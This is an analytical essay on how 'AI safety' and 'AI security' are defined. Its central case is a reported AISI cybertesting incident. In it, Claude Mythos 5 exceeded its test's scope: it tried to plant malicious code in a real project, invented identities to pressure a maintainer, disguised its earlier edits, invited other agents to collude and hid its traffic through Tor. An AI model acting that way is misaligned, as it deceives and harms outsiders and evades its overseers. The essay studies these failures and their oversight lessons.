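### The UK institute's change of name

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. It also said the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech.

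Security in this sense means protecting the public from people who misuse AI. Qi and colleagues had used the word for protecting an AI system from attackers, which they found compatible with the institute's definitions at the time, and had counted harm to the outside world under safety. "Security" in the institute's new name therefore covers much of what would have been safety under its earlier definitions.

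During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The incident fits neither meaning of security well. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the test, a hacking challenge, 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

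The agent behind the most serious attempt invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When people challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute's security staff noticed the agent only because it was sending data through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

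Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. At the time, the institute allowed open internet access in such tests as standard practice, but it no longer does. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour severe.

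### Which kind of robustness failed

Nobody had altered Mythos 5's inputs to make it misbehave, so it didn't fail a test of adversarial robustness. Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph wouldn't describe the failure either, even if the Act applied, because the AI attacked the software project and wasn't itself attacked.

The failure is closest to what alignment researchers mean by robustness. The agent worked under unusual conditions, with open internet access and a very hard task. It remained highly competent but did things its operators hadn't intended. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it is given. The word "reliably" makes robustness part of that definition.

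The institute had never told the agent to avoid social engineering or attacks through the internet, because it hadn't been clear that a model with alignment training needed such instructions. Under the rule that DeepMind's gridworld researchers used in 2017, this could be a specification problem, since the instructions left out something the operators wanted. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But the mistake can't explain all the misbehavior, which the institute also saw in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

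Another possibility is that the model thought its targets weren't real, in which case it might have had acceptable goals and a false belief about the world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

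These experiments make it less likely that an innocent mistake fully explains the original incident, but they don't rule it out. The recreated targets really were simulated, so the model had reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. A model may also give one answer when asked about harm but not consider the question while working. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, because otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test.

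A separate weakness in the institute's test environment was its open internet connection. The connection was part of the design, so no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. AISI now argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This is robustness in the security engineer's sense, and the institute could achieve it without changing the model.

### Proposals to fix the terms

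Qi and colleagues don't expect everyone to accept one set of definitions. They suggest comparing safety and security on four points: what needs protection, who or what threatens it, how to estimate the risk, and who is responsible for managing it. They want risk management to include both aims explicitly, whatever words people prefer. In their example, academics campaign for "AI safety" rules that they assume include security, but policymakers use a narrower definition that leaves it out, and neither group would necessarily notice the difference.

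They also use the distinction to explain an argument about jailbreaks. Critics say that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb instructions are too crude to be dangerous, so the jailbreak doesn't matter much. A security researcher can accept that the instructions are useless and still count the jailbreak as a failure, because somebody got past the developer's safeguard. If later models can give better instructions, the same weakness will matter more.

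This approach is easy to adopt, but the Mythos 5 incident shows a difficulty with it. The incident looks like a safety problem, because the harm would have fallen on outsiders and no attacker had interfered with the model. For safety problems, Qi and colleagues usually trust estimates based on past failures. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A worst-case analysis, as used in security, would have been more useful.

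Lin and colleagues want firmer boundaries between AI safety and AI security. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as remaining resilient against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that is safe in ordinary traffic is still insecure if someone can hack it. Biased training can lead a medical system to give unsafe advice even if its data is secure. These definitions match Article 15's division and, when the cause of a problem is known, make it easier to see which expertise it needs.

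The cause often isn't known, as with the two essays. The definitions also assume that only a person can intend to attack. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders as possible adversaries, and put misaligned AI under safety. On that basis, the Mythos 5 incident was a safety failure, even though the model had invented people to deceive a stranger. Lin and colleagues expect the distinction to help researchers choose the right tools, but the institute responded to the incident largely with security tools, such as tighter network controls.

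*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to set priorities for the field, recommends shared terminology. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Shared terminology isn't among the ten areas the participants rated most important. That is understandable, since shared definitions don't stop attacks, but work in several of the ten areas would be difficult without them. For example, companies can't easily share reports of AI security incidents if they disagree about whether an event like the one at the institute counts as an incident.

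Some researchers complain that AI security now often means guarding model weights, the parameters set by training, from hostile states. Anyone who copied the weights of a leading model could run it without its developer's safeguards. The agenda partly supports this complaint. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. Its fourth is hardware that protects weights, code and data while a system is running, and its eighth is a tamper-proof module for storing weights. None of its ten priorities is mainly about making a model harder to fool, which was the central problem of adversarial machine learning.

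But the complaint doesn't fit the whole list. Permissions for AI agents rank third, and managing the risks of agents throughout their use ranks tenth. Gekker and colleagues also want researchers to plan for AI systems that attack the computers they run on, which Lin and colleagues would presumably class as a safety problem. Some of Gekker's group have a commercial interest in these priorities. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed these interests, and independent reviewers checked whether the interests had influenced the recommendations.
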